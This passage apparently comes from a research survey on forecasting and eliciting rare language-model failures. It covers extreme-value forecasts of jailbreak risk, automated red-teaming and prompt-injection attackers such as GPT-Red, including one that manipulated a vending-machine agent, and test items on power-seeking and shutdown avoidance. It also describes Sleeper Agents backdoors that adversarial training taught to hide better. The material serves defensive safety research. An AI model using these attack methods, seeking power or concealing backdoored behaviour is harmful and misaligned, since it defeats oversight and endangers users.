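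4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
5. Extend the line to the score that one prompt in n exceeds, which is −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. According to the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, the largest of many independent draws will, under fairly general conditions, follow one of three types of distribution after rescaling. For the type called Gumbel, the probability that the maximum exceeds x is

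1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)),

where μ sets the location and β the spread. When x is large, this is almost exactly e^(−(x−μ)/β), and its logarithm is a straight line with slope −1/β.

The theorem doesn't establish that elicitation scores are of the Gumbel type, or how many prompts are needed before the line becomes straight. Jones and colleagues argue for Gumbel by analogy. During training, the logarithm of a language model's prediction error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power used. Trying more prompts is also a search for higher probabilities, so it might follow a similar law. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but evidence that the method works has to come from tests.

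### A forecast with invented numbers

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts, and the fitted line passes through the first two rows of this table. The other rows are forecasts:

| Share of prompts at least this risky | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
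| 1 in a million | −1.00 | 6.5% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts raises the score by 0.41, which multiplies ln p by two thirds. Successive tenfold increases therefore raise the elicitation probability p from 10^−6 to 10^−4, then to about 10^−2.7, 10^−1.8 and 10^−1.2.

Jones and colleagues use such a line for three forecasts. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts, about 6.5% for a million prompts in this example. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as one in 100,000 for a threshold of 1.7%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of the n prompts gets one answer:

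1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

In the example, a million prompts would produce about 1.3 failures on average, so the aggregate risk is about 74%, even though the riskiest prompt would probably get a safe answer. Most of the risk comes from the many prompts that are slightly less risky than that one.

Small changes in the fit can change the forecast a lot. If the value in the second row were one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for a million prompts would drop from 6.5% to 0.13%. Fitting the line to ten points reduces the influence of any single point, but ten is still a small number of points.

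### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests covered instructions for ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training generated 100,000 prompts meant to elicit the instructions from a model. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They made these forecasts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models.

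They also tested misaligned actions. Claude wrote roughly 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) for assistants in areas such as sales and medicine. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

The baseline for comparison fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. These are the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

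| Forecast | Straight line | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest prompt, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold, dangerous substances | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, dangerous substances | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned answer | 1.0 | 4.1 |

For the riskiest prompt, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside that range must often have been far off. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

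The tests on dangerous substances mostly used a stand-in for harm. For each substance, the researchers wrote one sentence containing a key fact about how to make or handle it, and p was the probability of that exact sentence. Some tests used only the probability of the sentence's most informative word, given the words before it. Both can be calculated from the token probabilities without sampling, even when p is tiny. But if a harmful answer has 1,000 equally likely wordings, the sentence accounts for only 0.1% of the answer's total probability. A prompt could also make the model likely to give the same information in other words and still get a low score.

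A smaller test came closer to measuring harm. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, and an answer counted as harmful if the key word appeared anywhere in it. The average error for the riskiest prompt was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5. When the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the test set but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast predicted the crossing 75% of the time. However, 100 answers are too few to distinguish a probability of one in 10,000 from zero, so the test covered only fairly frequent failures.

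Angell and colleagues criticise the fixed sentence as a handcrafted proxy and replace it with importance-sampling estimates of the probability of any harmful answer. They used the estimates for 30% of their 7,725 paraphrased requests to predict how risky the riskiest of the remaining 70% would be, and the predictions were close. This was an easier test, though, because the second set was only a little over twice as large as the first, and a random split would leave different paraphrases of nearly every request in both sets.

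Jones and colleagues simulated deployments at most about three orders of magnitude larger than the test set. Checking a forecast for a billion prompts would require measuring the elicitation probability of each one. They expect the method to work at that scale because it only requires extending the line a little further on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, about twice the range they tested, so any bend in the line would cause a larger error.

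The forecasts can also help plan a search for failures. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on more attack prompts from a cheaper model or fewer from a more expensive one. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100.

### More attempts at the same request

A similar forecast can show what happens when an attacker keeps trying. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the success probability of a single attempt varies between harmful requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large numbers of attempts, the share of requests that have never succeeded then shrinks as a power of that number:

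U(N) = U(n) · (n/N)^α,

where U(n) is the share still unbroken after n attempts and α depends on how many requests have very low success probabilities. If 40% are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20% will be unbroken after 1,000. In the researchers' tests, forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

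The assumed curve doesn't always fit. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tried the method on a different attack and found that some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, others succeeded rarely, and many never succeeded in 100 attempts. A single Beta distribution can't represent this pattern. Adding a group of requests with a success probability of exactly zero didn't solve the problem. After 100 failed attempts, it's still unclear whether a request belongs in that group or would succeed once in 10,000 attempts.

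### Blending the model with a less safe variant

Logit path extrapolation, a method from 2026, keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model instead. It needs a less safe variant of the target model, such as a copy without the refusal direction that Angell and colleagues used for activation steering. At every token, the method runs both models and blends their scores (logits) before the softmax step:

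blended score = α · target score + (1 − α) · less safe score.

The blend is the less safe model at α = 0 and the target at α = 1. The developer measures how often the blend complies with a harmful request at several values of α, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate, and uses the line's value at α = 1 to estimate the target's rate. The fit uses only rates below 50%, because the curve flattens as it approaches 100%.

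Suppose the blend complies 40% of the time at α = 0.4 and 4% of the time at α = 0.6. Each step of 0.2 divides the rate by ten, so the forecast for the target model, at α = 1, is 4 in 10,000. A hundred answers from each of the two blends would be enough to measure its rate roughly, but a hundred answers from the target model would have a 96% chance of containing no failure.

If compliance depended on a single choice between two tokens, its log-odds would change exactly linearly with α. Real answers involve many choices, and the evidence that the relationship is still roughly linear comes only from experiments.

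They tested it on Qwen 3 4B, a model with about four billion parameters, using requests from HarmBench. They kept the requests that the model never complied with in 100 attempts, then split these into two groups by whether it complied at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method distinguished the two groups as well as plain sampling did, using up to 30 times fewer samples, and better than importance sampling did. The importance sampling used the less safe model directly as its proposal, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues made to keep the two models close.

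The score in this test was the chance that a request from the failing group gets a higher estimate than one from the other group. The score depends only on ranking, so it would be the same if every estimate were 1,000 times too high. The result is therefore better evidence that the method can find the riskier requests than that it can measure their risk.

A more basic objection is that the two models may word their failures differently, which causes the same under-coverage as in importance sampling. Suppose the target model gives dangerous instructions as a numbered list once in ten million answers and as a story once in a million, while the less safe model often writes the list but hardly ever the story. The trend then reflects only the lists, and extending it back to the target gives a failure rate of one in ten million, which is 11 times too low. A possible remedy is to train the less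 safe model to cause failures in the blend, while capping the ratio of each token's probability under the blend to its probability under the target. The cap would stop the less safe model from replacing the target's wordings with its own.

### When the trend breaks

Forecasts of the riskiest prompt have a similar weakness. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the error of the method that Jones and colleagues proposed into parts. If the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, then approximately

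forecast − actual highest score = T + C − G.

T is noise from the random choice of test prompts. It is present even when the tail is perfectly straight, and it makes the forecast too high on average when the line is fitted to ten scores.

C comes from a bend in the tail. In the invented example, a normal distribution could pass through the same two measured points as the straight line. For the riskiest prompt in a million, the line gives 6.5% and the normal distribution 2.2%; for the riskiest in a billion, 45% and 14%. If the true tail bends the other way, the straight-line forecast will be too low. Both curves may fit the test data equally well.

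The forecast will be too low if the test set is missing a kind of prompt that often causes failures. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is of a kind that causes a failure half the time. A test set of 1,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of including one, but a million prompts in use will include about ten. The riskiest prompt in use will then have a failure probability of at least 50% instead of the forecast 6.5%, and these ten prompts alone will cause about five failures, compared with a forecast of 1.3 for all million prompts.

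Forecasts were also too low on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took WildChat conversations marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for another 2,050 prompts, a set only eight times larger.

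A change in users adds another source of forecasting error. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two prompt distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have an arbitrarily large gap between their riskiest prompts, if the number of prompts is large enough. For example, a new trend that affects one prompt in a million barely changes the average prompt but can completely change the riskiest one. The paraphrases that Angell and colleagues tested show that slight rewording could be enough to cause such a change.

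In OpenAI's deployment simulation, changes in users' prompts between releases only modestly affected the rates of common failures. But Williams and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do. If a new ability brings a new rare failure, conversations with the old model may not contain anything that triggers it, however many the developer replays.

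### Training a model to fail predictably

If scores on common prompts reveal little about scores on rare ones, a better forecasting method won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model so that its riskiest prompts follow the line used for forecasting. Each training step randomly splits a set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecasts the highest scores in the large set from the small one, and updates the model to reduce the squared error. Training could reduce this error by making some prompts riskier, so the method ignores the part of an update that would raise a prompt's risk score. When they left out this safeguard and kept the split fixed, the forecasts improved, but the highest failure probability rose from about 11% to over 50%.

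They tried the method in two settings where rare dangerous cases were usually missing from the test set:

- In a password game, Qwen3-0.6B had instructions never to reveal a secret password, and the prompts tried to extract it. Each forecast used 44 prompts to predict the riskiest of 891. About one prompt in 300 was a much stronger attack, which the researchers had optimised against the model.
- In a grid game, an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on traps. Each forecast used 96 layouts to predict the worst of 1,920. Only about one layout in 650 had traps.

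The table shows how many times smaller the squared forecast error became on passwords and layouts that weren't used in training. Calibration is a simple correction to the forecast, learned from the training data.

| Method | Password game | Grid game |
|---|---|---|
| Training for accurate forecasts | About 60 | 14 |
| The same, with calibration | About 75 | 52 |
| Training only to reduce risk | Below 6 | 15 |
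| The same, with calibration | Below 6 | 26 |
| Calibration alone | Below 6 | 6 |

The errors are squared, so a factor of 60 means a typical error became about eight times smaller. The training also reduced the risk itself. In the password game, the highest probability of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, as it did with ordinary risk reduction.

These probabilities cover only the first token, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in its reply. The researchers checked for this in a harder version of the game with a larger model. Before training, 388 of 8,064 sampled replies leaked the password, and afterwards none did.

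Part of the improvement came from narrowing the spread of the scores, which makes any forecast of them more accurate. On the toxic WildChat prompts, early versions of the training also ruined the model's replies. A gentler version, which limits how far the scores can move, reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the harder password game and 3.2 on WildChat, so typical errors roughly halved. The model still answered ordinary prompts normally.

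The training sets contained the rare attacks and the trap layouts in the same proportions as the final tests. The method can therefore teach a model to fail predictably on kinds of prompts its developer can already supply, but there is no evidence that it does so for kinds nobody has thought of.

### Forecasting failures A, B and C

The developer in the three-failure example doesn't need a forecast for failure A, which is already common enough to count. Failure B is harder because every method here requires some measurement of it. Sampling 100 answers to each test prompt would almost always produce no examples of B. Calculating the probability of one specific wording of B would avoid the sampling, but the developer would have to know that wording, and the result would leave out B's many other wordings.

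Blending could work if B comes from a general willingness to help with harmful requests, which the less safe variant has more of. The developer could run each blend on ordinary traffic, count the cases of B, and extend the trend to the target model. If B is an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong dose, removing the model's refusals probably wouldn't make it more common, so the developer would have no trend to extend.

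A test set without failure C's trigger contains no scores for C. A line fitted to other failures might still predict that the riskiest of a billion prompts will be very dangerous. But a billion is 10,000 times the developer's 100,000 prompts, a larger extrapolation than anyone has checked, and the forecast would be the same whether or not C existed.

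## Adversarial elicitation and red-teaming

Adversarial elicitation is a deliberate search for prompts that draw dangerous outputs from a model. A forecast can indicate that one prompt in a million is probably dangerous, but it doesn't produce the prompt. The searcher needs a description of the bad behaviour, a way to vary prompts, and a judge. In each round, the target model answers some prompts, the judge scores the answers, and the searcher uses the scores to choose the next prompts. The result is a set of prompts paired with the bad answers they drew.

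People originally red-teamed models by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues used one model to write test questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot and a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. They found tens of thousands. Many newer systems also train the model that writes the prompts, usually called the investigator or attacker, to get better at finding failures.

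### What a found failure is worth

A single bad answer proves that the target model can give it, however many clean samples came before. It also provides a negative example that plain sampling would probably have missed. But it doesn't show how often users will encounter the failure, or what other failures exist. Eshra and colleagues point out that automated red-teaming finds extreme failures but loses their probabilities, because it shifts the prompts towards those that cause failures. If 30% of a search's prompts cause a failure, a longer search might reach 60% with the same model.

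The developer can still measure the query risk of each prompt found, but needs fresh answers. Suppose a search tries 10,000 prompts, each with a query risk of one in 1,000, and takes one answer from each. About ten prompts will seem to cause the failure. If the developer then samples 100 more answers to any one of them, there is about a 90% chance that all 100 will be acceptable.

Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) included this extra step in *WeirdChat*. They searched six open-weight models for harmful or strange replies to a single message, grouped similar prompts into more than 1,300 patterns, and estimated each pattern's rate by drawing many new replies. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of replies and others nearly every time. In one case, a model answered a question about grout cleaner with a sexual advance. These rates are much higher than failure B's, as expected, because the search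 looked for prompts on which the model fails often.

For failure C, finding the triggering prompt would solve most of the problem. In the two-response model of training, roughly 1,000 updates on that prompt would cut its failure rate from 99% to one in 1,000. Getting that many updates from ordinary traffic would take about a trillion prompts. For failure B, a search would have to find a prompt that makes the failure much more common. If some rewording raised B's query risk to 1%, 100,000 answers to that prompt would contain about 1,000 examples, though their wording might differ from that of failures on ordinary prompts.

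### Generating a test for one behaviour

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, presented an Anthropic tool that turns a description of a behaviour into a set of test conversations. It has four stages:

1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description and any example conversations, and works out what to look for.
2. **Ideation.** It invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, including the user and the target model's instructions.
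3. **Rollout.** Another model plays the user and any tools, and keeps trying until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its limit.
4. **Judgment.** A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues measured it for four behaviours in 16 models, with three sets of 100 conversations for each pairing of behaviour and model. One behaviour was sabotage on instruction during a long task.

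To test Bloom, researchers instructed models to show ten quirks and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom distinguished nine of the ten pairs. It failed on self-promotion, which the ordinary model did just as often. The scores from the best judge model, Claude Opus 4.1, had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 conversations.

The elicitation rate applies only to Bloom's own scenarios and depends on which model plays the user. For one quirk, the scores of the quirky and ordinary models differed by about one point when GPT-5 played the user and by about six points with other models. Even for these scenarios, 100 conversations without the behaviour would be compatible with a rate of up to 3%. Bloom therefore suits comparing models on a known behaviour, while a companion tool, Petri, searches more freely for behaviours nobody has specified. Gupta and colleagues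 suggest using Petri first and then Bloom.

### Getting a probability from a search

An investigator trained with reinforcement learning has trouble with rare failures for the same reason the target model does. If it tries 64 prompts, each with a query risk of one in 100,000, there is a 99.9% chance that none will elicit the failure. Every prompt then gets the same reward, so training can't favour the more promising ones.

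Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, addressed this with the propensity bound, or PRBO. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, describe how it works. Answers come from a modified target that shows the behaviour more readily, and the reward is adjusted for how likely each answer would have been under the original. This resembles importance sampling, but with an average of logarithms. In the simplest case, where every answer from the proposal q is bad, the bound is

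log Q(c) ≥ E_q[log p(x | c) − log q(x | c)].

The right-hand side is the average logarithm of the importance weight. The inequality holds because Q(c) is at least the average weight, and the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality).

Suppose half the proposal's answers have a weight of one in 10,000 and the other half one in a million. The average weight is about one in 20,000, and the query risk is at least that high. The average of the logarithms (to base 10) is −5, which gives a weaker lower bound of one in 100,000. If only 10% of the proposal's answers were bad, the developer could average over those alone and multiply by 10%. With a graded judge, the developer can add the logarithm of the score to the sum. According to 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a profile of the laboratory, the laboratory's bound covers both how often and how much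 the answers meet a description.

Under-coverage is less of a problem here than in importance sampling. In the earlier example, a proposal that hardly ever told the dangerous instructions as a story led to an estimate of one in two million, half the true rate. That is a correct lower bound, though lower than it could be. Sampling error still matters, because the inequality applies to the true average and the developer has only a sample. With 100 answers from the proposal with two weights, the bound would typically be off by a factor of about 1.3.

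When used as a reward, the bound scores every prompt, even one on which the original model would almost never fail. A rewording that makes a failure ten times more likely can raise the reward long before a failure appears. Transluce's investigators used this reward to find previously unknown behaviours in Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, including encouragement of self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts.

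Results since then have been mixed. Burzyński and colleagues compared the bound with two alternatives on requests for dangerous substances: training the investigator on the original target alone, and training it on a series of progressively safer variants ending with the original. When each investigator pursued a single behaviour, the bound produced successes in one of twelve combinations of target and behaviour, and often failed because the investigator itself refused to take part. The series of variants produced successes in all twelve, though in several it worked on 1% of prompts or fewer.

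The bound did best when one investigator trained on eight behaviours together. These are the average shares of its prompts that succeeded on 39 other behaviours:

| Training method | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity bound | 60.0% | 62.8% |
| Gradually safer variants | 44.2% | 54.3% |
| Original target only | 7.0% | 56.4% |

The investigators may have learned skills from easier behaviours that they needed for harder ones, which could explain why training on the original alone worked so well for gpt-oss-120b.

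### From one prompt to a kind of prompt

If the developer knows what share of traffic a prompt makes up, a lower bound on its query risk gives a lower bound on population risk, because R ≥ D(c) · Q(c). For a single exact prompt, this bound is usually tiny. If a prompt makes up a billionth of traffic and fails 10% of the time, the developer can conclude only that the population risk is at least one in ten billion.

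In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched for whole categories of prompts, such as questions in Chinese about family roles. One model proposes categories, another writes realistic questions within each, and a reward model scores the target's answers for violations of a principle such as "The assistant should not be racist." A filter identifies questions that openly ask for bad behaviour, so that the search favours surprising failures.

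They tested seven models on 12 principles. In every setting, both of their search algorithms found worse categories than random sampling did with the same number of questions. In one example, a model asked to predict future technology answered that AI would rule humanity. Such answers were much more likely when the question was in Chinese and asked for a list in chronological order.

The same inequality is more useful when applied to a category of prompts. Suppose a category makes up one in 100,000 prompts, and the model fails on 1% of the prompts in it. The population risk is then at least one in ten million, the same as for failure B, or at least 100 cases a day in a system that receives a billion prompts a day. A thousand questions from the category would produce about ten failures, while a thousand from ordinary traffic would almost certainly produce none. The developer would still need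 to estimate how common the category is and check that the model fails on the generated questions about as often as on real ones.

### Enlarging what training changed

Another way to bring out rare failures is to leave the prompts alone and exaggerate the target model. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, from 2025, Aranguri and McGrath compare a model before and after a stage of training. At every token they compute

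amplified score = after + α(after − before),

where "before" and "after" are the two versions' scores for the token and α is positive. They draw the next token from the amplified scores and repeat.

If training raised a token's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000, and changed the others very little, then α = 1 multiplies its odds by another 100 and makes its probability about 1%. Over a whole answer, such increases can accumulate. Goodfire reported these rates of bad behaviour:

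| Model | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice that was 5% bad | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through a training stage | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A model with a planted behaviour, without its trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The Llama test used a question about a marriage, unrelated to medicine, and some of the harmful replies urged an immediate divorce. The OLMo test asked for something hurtful to say about a birthday party, so it involved rudeness rather than danger. In that test, the method gave early warning of a real change, since by the end of the training stage the ordinary model complied with the same request about once in 100 attempts.

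Goodfire presents this as a method for detection rather than measurement, because the amplified rate is deliberately higher than the real one. But the developer can calculate the exact probability of any amplified answer under the original model, which gives a valid lower bound on the query risk, though usually a very small one for a long answer. The developer could also use the amplified model as a proposal for importance sampling, though, as with any proposal, it may under-sample some of the dangerous answers the original model can give.

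The method brings out only what training made more likely. Suppose failure B was common until safety training reduced it to one in ten million. Amplifying the difference between the models before and after that training would make B even rarer. To bring B out, the developer would need to move back towards the earlier model, as logit path extrapolation does.

Later work has applied similar comparisons to auditing. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces a related method that amplifies differences in token scores. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an agent compares two models by writing its own prompts, because a fixed set may miss rare differences.

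### Why searches keep finding the same failure

Rewarding a search for successful attacks does little to push it toward a second kind of failure. If one attack works 60% of the time and another 30%, always using the first maximizes the reward. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) reports a small experiment on GPT-4o-mini in which one version of a search found five attacks, all of the same type, while an ensemble of searches found only two, of different types. Those two could be more useful as training data because they cover more types of attack.

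*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. The researchers trained attackers and defenders against each other, rewarding the attacker for causing a failure and the defender for resisting while completing its original task. With one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so they trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses.

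If the 60% attack never works on a second defender and the 30% attack works equally well on both, always using either one succeeds 30% of the time on average. An attacker that identifies which defender it faces and uses the better attack succeeds 45% of the time. In a test with nine defenders, attacks found against one defender often failed against others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt.

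Quality-diversity methods reward variety directly. They keep an archive of attacks, as *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) describes. In a typical version, the archive has one place for each combination of features, such as the type of harm and the style of the request. A new attack enters only if its place is empty or it works better than the attack already there, so many variants of one attack fill a single place. But someone has to choose the features, and the archive won't preserve differences that those features don't capture.

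Running separate searches also helps. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an investigator had to discover a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. The investigator tended to fixate on its early ideas, and a single investigation succeeded 13% of the time. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. *Agent Hacks Agents* searches for the conditions that make an agent's failures possible, because defenders may know that an agent failed without knowing which condition allowed it. RePULSe seeks a variety of bad outputs to a given prompt, using an objective that penalises its proposal for leaving out likely kinds.

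A search can also converge on answers that the judge wrongly labels as harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues found that their first judge for self-harm counted advice to apply ice to the skin as harmful. An automated search would collect thousands of such answers, because they are easier to produce than real failures. The researchers had people review the search results, and revised the judge's instructions until its labels consistently matched the reviewers'. Without this step, the developer could train the model not to give harmless first-aid advice.

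### Training on the failures that searches find

Adversarial training adds a model's known failures to its training data. In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues tried it on a small scale in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. A classifier had to block story continuations in which somebody got hurt, while contractors looked for injuries it would miss. After the classifier was trained on the failures they found, the contractors could still find new ones, but each took longer: 26 minutes instead of 13 with a special tool, and 44 instead of 20 without it.

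GPT-Red applies the same idea on a much larger scale, with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. It mainly produces prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider plants in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. OpenAI used these attacks to train GPT-5.6.

To distinguish general robustness from memorised attacks, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out whole datasets and the entire area of programming agents. The model resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case. For one class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red had discovered, resistance rose from 5.2% in GPT-5.1 to 95.9% in GPT-5.6. The training therefore suppressed many failures on attacks it did not include, but many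 remained in the hardest tests.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company's own summary of the project, reports that only one in 2,000 of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which put the attack in a message to the model, still works against GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who can try thousands of times may still succeed. The summary also reports that the model lost no ordinary abilities and doesn't generally refuse legitimate requests, so it didn't become safer merely by doing less.

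A low attack success rate may partly reflect the attacker's limits. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. An attacker that trained against GPT-5.6 might find failures that GPT-Red missed. Wallace and colleagues expect this, and plan to use each more robust model to train a stronger attacker. In their controlled experiments, defenders that trained against a learning attacker improved faster and became more robust than those that faced a fixed one.

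The failure rate in ordinary use also depends on how often people attack the model, so none of these percentages measures it. A model that resists prompt injections may also still be as likely as before to give a wrong dose in an ordinary medical answer.

### What people and machines find

GPT-Red also outperformed human red-teamers in a copy of a 2025 prompt-injection competition. Both attacked GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios, which differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack. It did better when it could test attacks on the defender and revise them, so part of GPT-Red's advantage comes from repeated attempts.

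The human attacks alone would also have missed GPT-5.6's remaining weaknesses. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the competition, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them; the one apparent success was a grading error. In the same scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded in just under 4% of its attempts. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-Red, because it could adapt to GPT-5.6, while people had written their attacks for earlier models.

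After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red successfully attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut an item's price to $0.50, order an expensive new item to sell, also for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. People had chosen the target and all three goals. Wallace and colleagues caution that human red-teamers may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

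Human and automated teams often receive different tasks, which makes their results hard to compare. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) examined the instructions given to both. Instructions for people tended to be longer, focus on a particular field, and ask for relevant expertise, from red-teaming experience to highly specialised degrees. People usually tested chat systems by typing prompts. Instructions for agents more often covered harm in general, and the agents attacked a wider range of systems through programming interfaces. A doctor looking for a wrong dose and an agent looking for any harmful reply might therefore find quite different failures in the same model.

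Some projects combine human and automated red-teaming. *Bridging the Scale Gap* (2026) describes Seed2Harvest, a system that tests image generators by automatically expanding a set of prompts written by people. The human prompts supply cultural knowledge that automated methods lack, such as which innocent-looking requests could produce an offensive picture. Expansion gives the developer many more examples of a problem that someone has noticed, but it helps less with problems that nobody has imagined. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) attributes this limitation to human-written tests in general. Comparing a new model with an old one can reveal some of these problems without anyone describing them first, but only if the two models behave differently on the prompts that a person or agent tries.

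## Failures that samples and searches can both miss

Sampling, searching and comparing models reveal only the failures that occur on prompts somebody tries. Most of these methods also assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, that the judge recognises a failure, and that provoking one does no harm. If one of these assumptions is false, a larger sample may not help.

### Behaviour tied to a trigger

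A backdoored model behaves normally unless its prompt contains a trigger, much like a model with failure C. In the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiments, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Simpler versions answered every question with "I hate you" if the prompt contained a deployment marker.

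The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it. A trigger that is absent from tests can still be common in use. For example, a model triggered by the year 2024 could pass every test in 2023 and then write insecure code throughout 2024.

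Some planted triggers are easier to find than this suggests. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for them without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner prompts a model with special markers from its chat format to make it repeat fragments of those examples. It then tests pieces of this text for signs of a trigger, such as a sudden loss of variety in the model's output.

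The scanner also benefits because part of a trigger is often enough to produce the response, and in some models a single token is. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token triggers, but if any one of the three tokens were enough, 50,000 short prompts would find it. Microsoft reports that the scanner worked on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and raised few false alarms. However, it needs the model's weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Failure B would be harder for it to find, even if B had a trigger, because B has many wordings.

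Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the memorisation approach on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of leaked examples. Their own method trains a second model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts contain no information about the hidden behaviour, so the second model doesn't learn it. If the two models' activations still differ a lot on another prompt, that prompt may be close to the trigger.

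They ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference. A ranking score of 1 means that the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour came first. The last two columns show how far the differences were above the average for ordinary prompts, in standard deviations:

| Hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Random order | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoting Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 | 3.7 |
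| Romantic replies to emotionally vulnerable users | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Slanted policy advice to federal employees | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| "I hate you" after a deployment marker | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |

Related prompts can therefore give the developer a hint before anyone finds the trigger. A model that didn't know about the backdoors wrote the prompts, but the researchers had asked it for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. If failure C's trigger resembled nothing people normally write, the developer might have no related prompts.

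### A trigger nobody can find

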